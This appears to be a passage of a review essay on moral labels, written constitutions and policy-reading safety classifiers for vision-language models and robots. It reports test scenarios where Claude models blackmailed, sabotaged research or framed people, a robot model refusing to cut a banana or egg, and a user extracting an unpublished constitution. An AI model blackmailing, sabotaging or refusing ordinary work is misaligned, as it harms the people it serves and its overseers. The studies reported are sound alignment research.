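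Many philosophers reject particularism. They reply that the apparent reversals come from describing the feature too loosely, and that "pleasure in another person's suffering" always counts against an act. The driver with the book fits this reply well. Reading at the wheel is wrong because it endangers other people, which is a general consideration, and the reading itself counts neither for nor against the act. NormLens shows that verdicts depend on context, but both sides accept this, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

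### Other ways of dividing morality up

Labels might also fail because they divide morality into the wrong categories. Moral Foundations Theory has serious rivals within psychology, and researchers using those theories would label the same photographs differently.

Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray reduce the moral categories to one, perceived harm. According to their theory of dyadic morality, people condemn an act to the degree that it resembles a template in which an agent intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. On this view, somebody who condemns flag-burning sees an injury to the nation or its veterans, even if nobody gets hurt, and betrayal and degradation are also kinds of perceived harm. The theory's weak point is that if any disapproval can count as perceiving harm, little could refute it.

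The template does show that foundation labels leave out who does what to whom. A photograph of a policeman clubbing a protester and one of a protester clubbing a policeman could both be labelled as harm. If that were their only label, MoralCLIP's training would treat them as morally identical. A dyadic labelling scheme would record the agent and the victim separately, and probably use a continuous scale instead of virtue, vice and neither.

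Oliver Scott Curry instead proposes more categories. His theory, morality-as-cooperation, holds that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of living together. It has seven domains: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property. Curry and two colleagues studied ethnographic records from 60 societies and found that people treated these behaviours as good almost without exception. The list leaves out sanctity but includes bravery and property, which have no corresponding foundations in Moral Foundations Theory.

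The choice between these lists affects how a model like MoralCLIP is trained, because the overlap between labels sets the training target. For example, a picture of a firefighter carrying a child out of a burning house could be compared with two captions, one describing a nurse feeding a patient and the other a soldier holding a bridge alone so that his unit can escape. The labels below are invented but plausible, and the targets come from MoralCLIP's formula, in which +1 means identical labels and −1 means no overlap.

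| | Moral foundations | Morality-as-cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter (picture) | Care | Group, bravery |
| Nurse (caption) | Care | Group |
| Soldier (caption) | Loyalty | Group, bravery |
| Target for firefighter and nurse | +1 | 0 |
| Target for firefighter and soldier | −1 | +1 |

Training pushes the firefighter and the soldier as far apart as it can with one list and pulls them together with the other, so the arrangement reflects the choice of list rather than anything found in the photograph.

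Defenders of labels can fairly answer that a category doesn't have to be fundamental to be useful. A moderator who wants to find pictures of cruelty can use a label for harm whichever psychologist turns out to be right, and different lists of labels can coexist. This answer works better for methods that make the categories easy to change. A developer who has trained a small classifier on top of an unchanged encoder can replace its categories in an afternoon, but if she has reshaped the embedding space around five moral foundations, she has to retrain the encoder and perhaps everything built on it.

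Even a good list of moral labels does not settle what anyone should do. Suppose that the woman in the shop is stealing to feed her children, and that raters label the picture as both upholding care and violating fairness. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would ask whether the theft reduces suffering overall. A deontologist, who judges acts by duties and rules, would ask whether hunger cancels the duty not to steal. A virtue ethicist would ask what the theft reveals about the woman's character. All three could accept both labels and still disagree about whether she acted rightly. Vida and colleagues found that only 16 of the papers they surveyed discussed such theories in any detail.

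### Delphi

Researchers have tried to get moral verdicts directly from text on a large scale. In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi on a public website, where anyone could type in a situation and receive a moral judgement. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that they took a language model with 11 billion parameters, already trained on common-sense questions, and trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements from crowdworkers. Most of the workers were educated, white and American.

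Delphi adjusted its judgements to context in ways that a list of good and bad words could not. It judged killing a bear to be wrong, killing a bear to save a child to be okay, and killing a bear to please a child to be wrong. On new examples from the Norm Bank, it matched people's judgements 92.8% of the time. GPT-4, given no examples to learn from, matched them 79.5% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues take this gap as evidence that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. The comparison has the same flaw as MoralCLIP's retrieval test, because Delphi had trained on the Norm Bank and GPT-4 had not. An older model, GPT-3, rose from 60.2% to 82.8% once its prompt included some examples, so part of the gap must come from the models not knowing how these raters answer. Delphi reached 86.9% when trained on a thousandth of its data, which fits the view that models learn most of their moral structure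 before anyone gives them labels.

Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors to Delphi's website soon found it easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. Delphi also approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called spending $15 billion wasteful. Within days the site carried a disclaimer, and shortly afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes before they could ask anything. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the developers admitting that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, such as running a red light in an emergency or stealing money to feed hungry children.

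Jiang and colleagues later measured how often Delphi denied rights to particular groups of people. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people or people from places in conflict. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, it rejected only 0.2%. Delphi may therefore have rejected some of the original statements because it treated them as claims about how the world is.

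### The critique of Delphi and the reply

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), the first version of the critique, appeared the month after Delphi's release. In the next version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues argue that any such system is "unsafe at any accuracy" because the task itself is a mistake.

Critics first object that the data reduce situations to snippets such as "stealing money if you are bored", although nobody knows in advance which details a moral judgement will need. They cite an experiment in which people resolved dilemmas differently in virtual reality than when they read them. The data also mix moral judgements with other kinds. For example, Delphi judged that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is bad, which is sound health advice but not a moral verdict.

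Jiang and colleagues had called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it describes people's moral opinions. Talat and colleagues mainly argue that answering a situation with "it's wrong" amounts to telling people what to do, whatever the system's makers intended. They add that people form their ethics by debating and contesting existing norms, and that nobody can argue with an average of crowdworkers' judgments or hold it to account.

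This objection goes too far when used against every kind of moral prediction. "About 80% of American raters would call this wrong" is a description that a sociologist could check. Delphi's answers left out who was judging and what share of them agreed. A developer can include that information, both in answers like Delphi's and in labels on pictures. But if a platform deletes every picture that most raters would dislike, it is using the prediction as a rule, and somebody has to defend that rule however the label is worded.

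The 2025 journal version of the Delphi paper answers several of these concerns. Jiang and colleagues now say that Delphi predicts the judgements of US participants, that they don't necessarily endorse those judgements, and that it isn't ready to be an authoritative guide for anyone. Talat and colleagues had complained that almost all the original authors were computer scientists, and the 2025 author list includes a philosopher, Regina Rini.

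The new version also gives the project a philosophical basis. In 1951 John Rawls proposed looking for moral principles by studying people's judgements of many particular cases. He later argued that people must also correct their judgements in the light of their principles, a two-way process that philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues admit that Delphi completes only the half that starts from cases, and they built two hybrids to suggest how the other half might work.

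One hybrid, Delphi+, was trained on extra judgements of queries from the public website, many of them about race and gender. It rejected 0.7% of the human rights statements, compared with Delphi's 1.3%. The other hybrid breaks a situation into parts. For "mass genocide for greater good", it collects Delphi's separate judgements of the genocide and the greater good, and adds rules such as "do not kill" from the philosopher Bernard Gert. It then picks the verdict that contradicts the fewest of these judgements and rules. This improved accuracy by 3.7% on deliberately provocative queries but reduced it by 2.0% on ordinary ones.

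Both hybrids are improvements, but neither is reflective equilibrium in Rawls's sense, because the developers chose Gert's ten rules in advance and no judgement about a case could lead the system to revise one. People still need to have the debate that Talat and colleagues care about. In the second hybrid, however, Delphi's judgement of the whole situation becomes one piece of evidence among several, and a reader can see which pieces produced the answer.

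### Scenarios that have done the work already

Matching people's verdicts would be poor evidence of moral competence even if the people were always right. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compare it to predicting people's answers to maths questions. A system that did this perfectly would reproduce people's mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and would not be good at maths.

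Critics of moral labels also suspect that the usual tests are too easy, because most of the skill lies in noticing and describing the moral problem in a scene such as a busy shop, and the test's writer has already done that. Someone who writes "a woman steals bread to feed her children; was she wrong?" has left out irrelevant details such as the weather and the brand of the bread, chosen the word "steals", and made it clear that there is a moral question to answer.

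Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models, and found this sort of packaging in almost all of them. All but one scored models on their verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with some reference standard. Only one gave models a raw stream of information and required them to pick out what mattered. Five used something other than text, but Snoswell and colleagues note that even those presented a neatly cut segment.

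A photograph can include incidental detail that a sentence would leave out. But many of SMID's photographs came from searches for moral concepts, so someone had already identified their moral point before a rater or a model saw them. MoralCLIP's scores on those photographs are therefore little evidence of whether it would detect a pickpocket in the background of a holiday photo.

Kilov and colleagues ran two text-only experiments to test how much the presentation of a scenario matters. In the first, six language models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 scenarios from published datasets. They had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs, without being asked whether they agreed with the verdict. For the second experiment, the researchers prepared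 12 new scenarios from unpublished stories, removing morally loaded words and leaving in irrelevant details. They also added professional philosophers as a comparison group.

They analysed the comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every system a score. If two systems have scores a and b, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Ordinary people's score is fixed at 0, so a model with a score of 0.33 would win 58% of its comparisons with them. The table gives the results for identifying morally relevant features, with the implied win rate against people in brackets.

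| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | No significant difference |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |

Four models outperformed people on the published scenarios, but none did on the new ones, where three did worse. Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighing the features. In the second experiment, no model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching conclusions. The models' weakness seems to be in noticing what matters rather than in reasoning about it afterwards.

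The effect is modest, and its cause is uncertain. The new scenarios were noisier, but they also couldn't have been in the models' training data, and most of the judges were now British instead of North American. Testing tidy and untidy versions of the same story would have separated these explanations, but Kilov and colleagues did not do this. They also compared each model's first answer to a scenario with the best of several human answers, so "worse than people" means worse than a good human answer. That can't explain the reversal, since they did it both times. The philosophers scored no better than anyone else, so either philosophical training doesn't help with such cases or lay judges can't recognise when it does. The successors to all six models may do better.

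### Labels as inputs to a judgement

Most of these objections are much weaker if a label is an input to a moral judgement rather than the judgement itself. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from the laboratory where Kilov and Lazar work, describes a text-only example. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine had GPT-4 extract features that moral psychologists consider important, and used those features to predict when people would allow someone to break a rule. This method scored 84.34 out of 100, about 20 points above the previous best. Because the test measured how well the predictions matched people's verdicts, the result is stronger evidence for the method than for moral competence.

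For pictures, the equivalent would be a label such as "possible theft" or "someone here may be in need", with the rest left to a person or a model with more information. The photograph of the woman and the loaf needs both labels, with opposite poles, so the labels must be allowed to conflict. MoralCLIP derives its labels from a single overall moral rating, which rules that out. Rating each action separately would fix this, preferably with "can't tell" as an allowed answer.

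A content filter can work with simpler moral labels than an assistant that gives advice. If a platform bans photographs of beatings, the people who wrote the rule have already made the moral judgment, so the filter doesn't have to decide whether a man hitting someone with a stick was defending himself, as an assistant advising him would.

Moral grounding is weakest when it builds a single taxonomy into the embedding space and treats shared labels as moral similarity. This version is the hardest to revise if the taxonomy is wrong, and it doesn't record who did what to whom. There is a better case for training a model to notice morally relevant features, and the results of Kilov and colleagues strengthen it, because their models fell short at noticing them. Labelled pictures could plausibly improve that skill if they included cluttered scenes in which nobody had pointed out the moral detail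 beforehand.

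## The alternative of written principles

A moral label comes without a reason, so someone who disagrees with it has little to argue against. Changing it means rating pictures again and retraining the model. Proponents of written principles agree that moral content should be explicit, but they would put it in ordinary sentences that people can read, dispute and amend, such as "do not show people who died in an accident".

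Giving a model written principles is a fairly new option. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) that in 2009 roboticists said they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine because the laws were in English. Models that follow instructions have removed that obstacle.

### Critique against a constitution

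The best-known way to train a model on a constitution is Constitutional AI. A language model answers a request, criticises its answer using the constitution, and rewrites the answer. For example, if a user asks for a caption mocking a stranger in a photograph, the model might first write a joke, then note that it demeans someone who can't respond, and finally write a harmless caption instead. Comparisons between such drafts then replace people's ratings as training data.

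The AI company Anthropic uses a constitution to train its Claude models, and published a new version in January 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, the company had been training Claude on simple principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, and now wants to teach it why it should act in certain ways.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether training examples work better when they include reasons. They used text-only scenarios in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of the assistant behaving well in similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new transcripts with an extra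 instruction that made the assistant more likely to discuss its ethics and values, and removed the instruction before training. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%.

A less obvious dataset worked even better. The user faces the dilemma in this dataset, and the assistant only gives advice. Claude wrote each question and a draft answer, then rewrote the answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view. Three million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of this advice produced a rate of about 1%, which had taken about 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the test. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

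These results are good evidence that models learn more from examples of right conduct when the examples include the reasoning. They are weaker evidence for the constitution itself, because leaving out the rewriting removes both the constitution and the second draft, and a second draft might have helped even without the constitution. In a separate, more direct test of the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about it and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, which cut the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But the stories may explain much of that drop, since stories alone had also lowered the rate of misconduct.

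Anthropic tested its own models on fictional scenarios, none of which involved pictures. If the result extends to images, a picture labelled "harm, vice" would teach a model less than the same picture with an explanation of who is being harmed and why the harm is wrong.

### Constitutions for robots

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a written constitution to a vision-language model that checks a robot's instructions. In one example, the model received an instruction to leave a stove unattended, along with a picture of a kitchen where the stove was lit. It flagged the instruction as breaking the rule about fire hazards and proposed turning the stove off first.

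The researchers generated most of their rules from pictures. They took an ordinary frame from a video of a home or office, asked a model to suggest a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to the table, and had an image generator edit the frame to show it. The model then invented a job for a robot in that scene, wrote some good and bad instructions for it, and wrote rules against the bad ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

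A language model can also amend the rules by inventing a case that a rule handles badly, rewriting the rule to cover it, and repeating this until it finds no more such cases. Asimov's First Law, for example, forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would rule out life-saving surgery. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judgments of 1,140 of the instructions. In the reversed condition, the researchers prompted the model to swap good and bad but to obey its constitution if it had one.

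| Constitution | Length in characters | Ordinary use | Reversed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Good person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Sermanet and colleagues rank the last constitution first, with an average of 84.3% over the two conditions. In ordinary use, it scored only about four points higher than having no constitution. Some of that gain may come from the wording of the question, since the model without a constitution had to say whether an instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it breaks a rule. They also tried 339 constitutions, so the best one's score will be partly due to luck.

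The "good person" constitution did at least as well as the long one in ordinary use with a tiny fraction of the text, but much worse when the prompt reversed the model's values. A short principle therefore relies on the moral sense the model already has from training, while a long constitution specifies more of the behaviour. But the long one is nearly 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel, and few people would read it closely enough to dispute it.

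Rules can also fail in simple cases. During a live demonstration, the model refused to let a user cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues consider the first refusal a failure of common sense, but not the second, since people disagree about using animals for food. They propose that communities amend the rules to fit their own values.

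### Reasoning over a written specification

A developer can also train a model to work through a written specification before it acts. The best-known version for text models is deliberative alignment. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) cites evidence that this training made models harder to trick and less likely to refuse harmless requests. It also cites a study that found a trade-off between reasoning ability and safety.

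Jindal and colleagues applied the idea to pictures in ASIMOV-2.0, the successor to the first benchmark. One part has 164 pictures, each with a written limit on what a robot can do. For example, the robot may need both arms for anything over 10 kilograms and be unable to lift more than 20. The model has to point to the objects the robot can safely handle. The leading models of September 2025 pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

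The researchers then trained one of Google's robotics models on 200 more pictures with limits. The examples showed it how to list every object in the picture, mark each as allowed or forbidden, and point only to the allowed ones. Afterwards, reinforcement learning penalised it for pointing to anything forbidden. The model ended with the lowest violation rate of all those tested, and its reasoning was half as long as before.

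The training and test pictures came from the same process, so the model may do less well on pictures from other sources. The limits were also physical rather than moral. Still, unlike a fixed label, the marks depend on the rule, so the same toolbox is allowed for one robot and forbidden for another.

*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, reports that Google has since added another test to the series, ASIMOV-Agentic, with the Gemini Robotics 2 release of July 2026.

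### Classifiers that read the policy

Content filters can use written principles more directly, by receiving the policy together with each picture. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) trained vision-language models to do this. The default policy has nine categories, including hate, nudity, weapons and animal cruelty. Each category lists what a picture should not contain and what it can contain. A platform in a country where cannabis is legal can move cannabis from the first list to the second. The model returns a rating of safe or unsafe, a category and a short explanation.

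The researchers took unsafe pictures, declared the relevant category acceptable, and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that the model would read the policy rather than memorise verdicts. Many of the pictures came from SMID, the database behind MoralCLIP's labels, but the researchers re-rated them under their own policy.

The larger LlavaGuard model scored 90.8% on balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe pictures. GPT-4o scored 72.9%. The classifier by Schramowski and colleagues, which learned a single moral label from SMID, scored 69.7%, even though its training data included some of the test pictures. Part of the gap is due to LlavaGuard's training on this policy.

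Helff and colleagues measured policy-following separately. They combined P, the percentage of altered policies that a model handles correctly, with its balanced accuracy A:

score = 2PA / (P + A)

Every altered policy in the test reclassifies an unsafe picture as safe. A model that calls every picture safe has P = 100 and A = 50, so it scores 10,000 / 150, or about 66.7. One commercial-grade filter, Llama Guard 3, scored 66.9 while catching fewer than 1% of the unsafe pictures. LlavaGuard's 89.9 is a real achievement, since it caught 91% of them, but the test doesn't measure whether a model will block a picture when the policy becomes stricter.

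Later classifiers also accept policies that their users can change. *SafeVision* (2025) describes adding new categories of harm through the prompt, and *SingGuard* (2026) applies a similar method to conversations that include pictures. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test that changes policies in both directions. It pairs each of 265 pictures with between seven and eight sets of rules on average. For nearly every picture, some sets require the model to block it and others require the model to pass it.

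### One photograph under two policies

Under two of Song and colleagues' policies on nudity, a general social network should keep a photograph of sumo wrestlers in a match, but a strict family site should remove it. The social network's policy blocks content such as exposed genitals but allows bare skin that belongs to a sport or a cultural custom. The family site's policy blocks that too.

Now suppose both sites use a filter that removes every picture with a vice label. SMID-style raters might label the wrestlers as neither virtuous nor vicious, or as degradation if the raters disliked the near-nudity.

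| Basis for the decision | Social network | Family site |
|---|---|---|
| Each site's written policy | Keep | Remove |
| Fixed label "neither" | Keep | Keep |
| Fixed label "degradation" | Remove | Remove |

Whichever label the raters choose, the filter makes a mistake on one of the sites. Better raters can't prevent this, because the photograph and its label are the same on both. The family site could collect its own labels and train its own filter, but it would have to do so again whenever its standards changed. With a written policy, it would only have to write a new sentence.

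The written policies still depend on labels, but of a different kind. To establish the right answers, Song and colleagues had three vision-language models record facts about each picture, such as whether it shows a weapon or a traditional sport, and took the majority's answer. A computer program then applied each policy to those facts, so two sites with different policies can reach different decisions from the same facts.

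Some of the facts are really judgements, however, such as whether a picture is a recognised work of art or whether a pose is sexually suggestive. People from different cultures or generations would judge these differently. A policy that makes an exception for art leaves the model to decide what counts as art, and the policy's readers can't see how the model decides.

### Who writes the policy

Written policies answer part of the cultural objection. Raters who disagree about the sumo photograph don't have to settle on one label, because different communities can adopt different rules. Sermanet and colleagues decline to recommend a universal constitution because robots will work under different laws and customs. If a platform publishes its rules, a user whose photograph it removes can also quote the sentence she thinks is wrong.

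An individual user still can't change a site's policy. The operator writes it, and may care more about the majority of users, advertisers or the government than about her. Helff and colleagues warn that people could use a tool like theirs to suppress content from marginalised groups. An adjustable policy makes this easier, because a censor only has to write a sentence rather than find sympathetic raters.

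Anthropic's constitution raises the same problem on a larger scale. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models as co-authors and thanks colleagues and outside reviewers. Anyone may copy and adapt the text, but only Anthropic decides which version it trains Claude on. For a time, the public couldn't read it. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of the document in late 2025, before Anthropic had published it. The published version runs to more than 35,000 tokens.

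Naming the authors is still an improvement on SMID, whose ratings nobody intended as rules. The fair procedures Gabriel proposes could apply to policies too, and they would be easier to carry out, since a representative group can debate twenty sentences more easily than 15,000 pictures. But a group that agrees on "respect human dignity" may disagree about what that principle requires for a particular photograph, and the model then applies its own interpretation.

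### Whether the model sees what the rule covers

Defenders of moral labels can also use their argument about representation against written principles. A rule against helping people humiliate others is useless if the model misclassifies a humiliation as a party game. On this view, written principles depend on moral perception and so can't replace it, and a model acquires that perception from labelled pictures.

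Some evidence supports the reply. When Jindal and colleagues described dangerous situations in words, the three leading models identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 points lower on videos than on text, and GPT-5 scored 40 points lower, though Gemini 2.5 Pro lost much less. The videos showed different situations from the texts, so some of the videos may have been harder. Song and colleagues found that models did better with nudity and violence, which are easy to spot, than with private information or regulated goods, where identification may depend on a small detail.

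Other results suggest that models often identify the relevant fact but fail to apply the rule. One of Jindal and colleagues' pictures shows a climbing rope so hot from friction that it glows and smokes. The robot's rule was not to touch anything hot from friction, and the task was to point to the items it could touch. Before the extra training, the model described the hot section correctly and stated in its answer that it must avoid that section, but then pointed to it. Helff and colleagues likewise found that the model they started from described pictures well but largely ignored changes in the policy.

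Song and colleagues' main measure uses pairs of policies that require opposite decisions about the same picture. A model gets credit for a pair only if it is right under both policies. If only the decision to block or pass counted, random guessing would succeed on 25% of the pairs.

| Model | Accuracy | Pairs with both decisions right |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard-VL | 53.4% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% |
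| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard (larger version) | 78.1% | 72.1% |

People were about 89% accurate. A score below 25% on the pairs suggests that a model usually gives the same answer whatever the policy, but it doesn't show which step went wrong. A model that overlooks the wrestlers' bare skin would pass the photograph under both policies, so the failure could still be one of perception.

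The training of PolicyShiftGuard, Song and colleagues' own model, gives a better indication. One part of its loss compares two policies for the same picture, and trains the model to score "block" higher under the policy that forbids the picture than under the one that allows it. Without this part, the larger model's average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2. Both versions were trained on the same kinds of picture, so much of the improvement probably came from learning to use the policy. However, the model's accuracy was only 69.9% on policies unlike those in its first stage of training, compared with 86.3% on familiar ones.

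SafeGuard-VL is a useful test of the labellers' reply because its developers taught it to understand unsafe content before teaching it to reason about policies (*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, 2026). It beat earlier methods on its developers' own benchmark but got only 4% of Song and colleagues' pairs right, so learning to recognise unsafe content was evidently not enough.

The labellers are right that a model can't apply a rule to something it doesn't recognise, but what it has to recognise depends on the rule. To apply the family site's policy on sumo, it has to recognise a sport and bare skin, and a plain description is more useful for this than a label such as "degradation". But to apply a broader principle, such as the one against humiliation, it has to recognise that someone is being made to look ridiculous against their will, which is close to making a moral judgement. Training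 on labelled pictures could help most with principles like this one, but none of these studies tested whether labels based on moral foundations help a model apply a written policy.

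## Whether moral behaviour learned from text carries over to images

A vision-language model learns about right and wrong mostly from text, and developers do most of its safety training in text too. If the resulting behaviour carries over to images, developers have little reason to label photographs with moral concerns. Otherwise, a model could respond appropriately to a situation described in a written conversation but carelessly to the same situation seen through a robot's camera.

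It is reasonable to expect some carry-over, because in the common design the same weights process both words and pictures. A small connecting network converts the encoder's embeddings of a picture into the form in which the language model receives words. If a photograph of a beating produces much the same internal activity as the sentence "a man is beating another man", the model should treat the photograph as it has learned to treat the sentence. In a simple example, the classifier that Jeong and colleagues trained on written scenarios also worked on some kinds of photograph.

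As with written rules, the model may still miss the relevant fact in the picture, in which case it needs better perception. If it detects the fact but doesn't respond as it would to the same fact in writing, it needs some other kind of training.

### One dilemma in three forms

In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same moral dilemmas as text, captions and images. Their benchmark, Moral Dilemma Simulation, generates cases from 23 basic dilemmas, including a runaway trolley, a sinking lifeboat and a hiring decision. Each dilemma has eight versions, which differ in whether the harm is direct, whether it is a means or a side effect, and whether the decision-maker gains from acting.

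The program produced 84,240 samples. Of these, 2,105 vary only the number of lives at stake. Another 71,895 vary one characteristic at a time, such as a person's age or profession, and 10,240 vary several at once in the trolley dilemma.

In the text form, the model read a short description of the dilemma. In the image form, it saw a scene in the style of an old computer game, with the description written on it. In the caption form, it first described that image and transcribed the writing, then answered using only what it had written. In every form, it could answer only yes or no.

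The difference between text and images was clearest in Llama-3.2-90B. With text, its probability of choosing to act was about 0.1 when acting would kill ten people for each one saved, and about 0.6 when it would save ten for each one killed. With images, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the ratio. With captions, most models answered much as they did with text.

Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4o-mini also became much less sensitive to the number of lives when given images. LLaVA-v1.6-34B went from almost never acting with text to almost always acting with images, but its answers to text had not depended on the numbers either. In the examples that Yang and colleagues print, "yes" always means acting, so LLaVA may simply tend to answer "yes" when given an image.

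Such a habit is less likely to explain another result. Within each form, Yang and colleagues estimated how much a model's willingness to act changed when the harm was a means to an end, or when the decision-maker benefited. They report these effects in log odds, which the table converts into the probability of acting for a model that would otherwise act half the time.

| Model and circumstance | Text | Caption | Image |
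|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-90B, harm as a means | 40% | 44% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini, harm as a means | No significant effect | 50% | 54% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B, personal benefit | 46% | 49% | 61% |

With images, the models' reluctance to use people or to profit from acting disappeared or reversed. Captions alone produced part of this change, more than a third of it for Llama, so the caption results match the text results less closely for these two factors than for the number of lives.

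### Writing inside the picture

Yang and colleagues conclude that visual input bypasses the safer habits that models learned from text. They suggest that pictures trigger something like the fast, intuitive thinking that psychologists distinguish from slow, deliberate thinking. However, the models had to answer with a single word in all three forms, so they had no more room to deliberate in the text form than in the image form. The experiment therefore can't show that intuition replaced deliberation.

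It is also unclear whether the scene contributed to the change. The image form contains the whole written dilemma, so the model had to read the words from pixels. Yang and colleagues did not test an image of the text alone on a blank background. If Llama's answers had been just as flat with that image, the change would have come from presenting the text as an image rather than from the figures on the tracks.

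On the samples that vary the number of lives, every model could transcribe the writing with at least 95% similarity, so illegible text does not explain the results there. The results are less certain on the samples that vary several characteristics at once, where GPT-4o-mini reached only 67% and Llama 84%, partly because models sometimes refused to transcribe. Even a model that can transcribe a number when asked may fail to use it when answering a different question.

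The caption form also gave the model an extra step. The prompt told it to describe the consequences and the moral conflict before answering, while in the image form it had to answer at once. This step, rather than the removal of the picture, could explain the better results with captions. Researchers could test this by having a model write the same description and then answer with the image still in view.

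Even so, several models gave different answers to the same dilemma depending on how it was presented. A developer who tested Llama only with text would have been wrong about how it responds to images.

### Equal treatment counted as a loss

Yang and colleagues also measured whom the models preferred to save. In text, the models strongly preferred humans to animals. They also favoured the young over the old, civilians over criminals, women over men, sick people over healthy ones and the poor over the rich. With images, nearly all of these preferences shrank towards zero, which the researchers describe as a collapse of the values the models hold in text.

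A model that no longer favours saving a child over a crab has probably lost something worth keeping. But a rescue robot that gives a rich man and a poor man the same chance is arguably fairer than one that favours either. A preference for saving women over men is not obviously right either, and many people would consider losing it an improvement.

Wealth, health and education aren't visible in the scenes, so only the writing distinguishes a rich character from a poor one. A model that made little use of the writing would therefore lose its preference between them. This can't be the full explanation, because preferences between characters who look different, such as children and adults, also shrank.

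Yang and colleagues draw a seemingly opposite conclusion from the trolley samples, that images amplify demographic bias. They trained a simpler program to predict each model's answers, then used it to estimate how much the number of lives, the characters and a general tendency to act each contributed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share due to the characters rose from 58% with captions to 95% with images, while the share due to the number of lives fell from about 22% to less than 5%.

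These are shares of a total, so one can rise because another falls. Suppose characters shift a model's decisions by 6 units and everything else shifts them by 4, so characters have a 60% share. If images reduce these shifts to 1.9 and 0.1, the characters' share rises to 95%, even though they have less than a third of their former influence. The shares therefore show that numbers mattered less relative to characters, but not that the model became more prejudiced.

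### Several actions in one picture

In Moral Dilemma Simulation, the picture repeats information already in the text. In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use a picture that adds information. Their dataset has 8,444 AI-generated images and 21,977 written actions, with several actions for most images. Three people from the United States or the United Kingdom rated each action from 1 to 5 for how acceptable it was in its scene, and said whether they had based their rating on the text, the image or both. The image played a part in 82% of cases.

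In one example, someone accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. This sounds risky from the text alone, but the picture shows an overheated person and a worried-looking passer-by in a public place in daylight, and the raters found the action neutral. They condemned another action in the same scene, pressuring somebody to drink from an opened bottle, based on the words alone.

Park and colleagues compared pairs of actions in the same picture whose average ratings differed by at least a point. Six models ranked the better-rated action first in only 53% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model and prompt, where guessing would give 50%. One human rater's ordering matched the other two raters' average 72% of the time, so people disagreed a good deal but still did clearly better than the models.

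On a standard measure of ranking quality, the same models scored between 0.93 and 0.95 out of 1. That measure is very forgiving with short lists. With the ratings as weights, two actions that people rated 4 and 3 would score

(3 + 4 / log₂ 3) / (4 + 3 / log₂ 3) ≈ 0.94

in exactly the wrong order. The high scores are therefore compatible with knowing almost nothing about the order.

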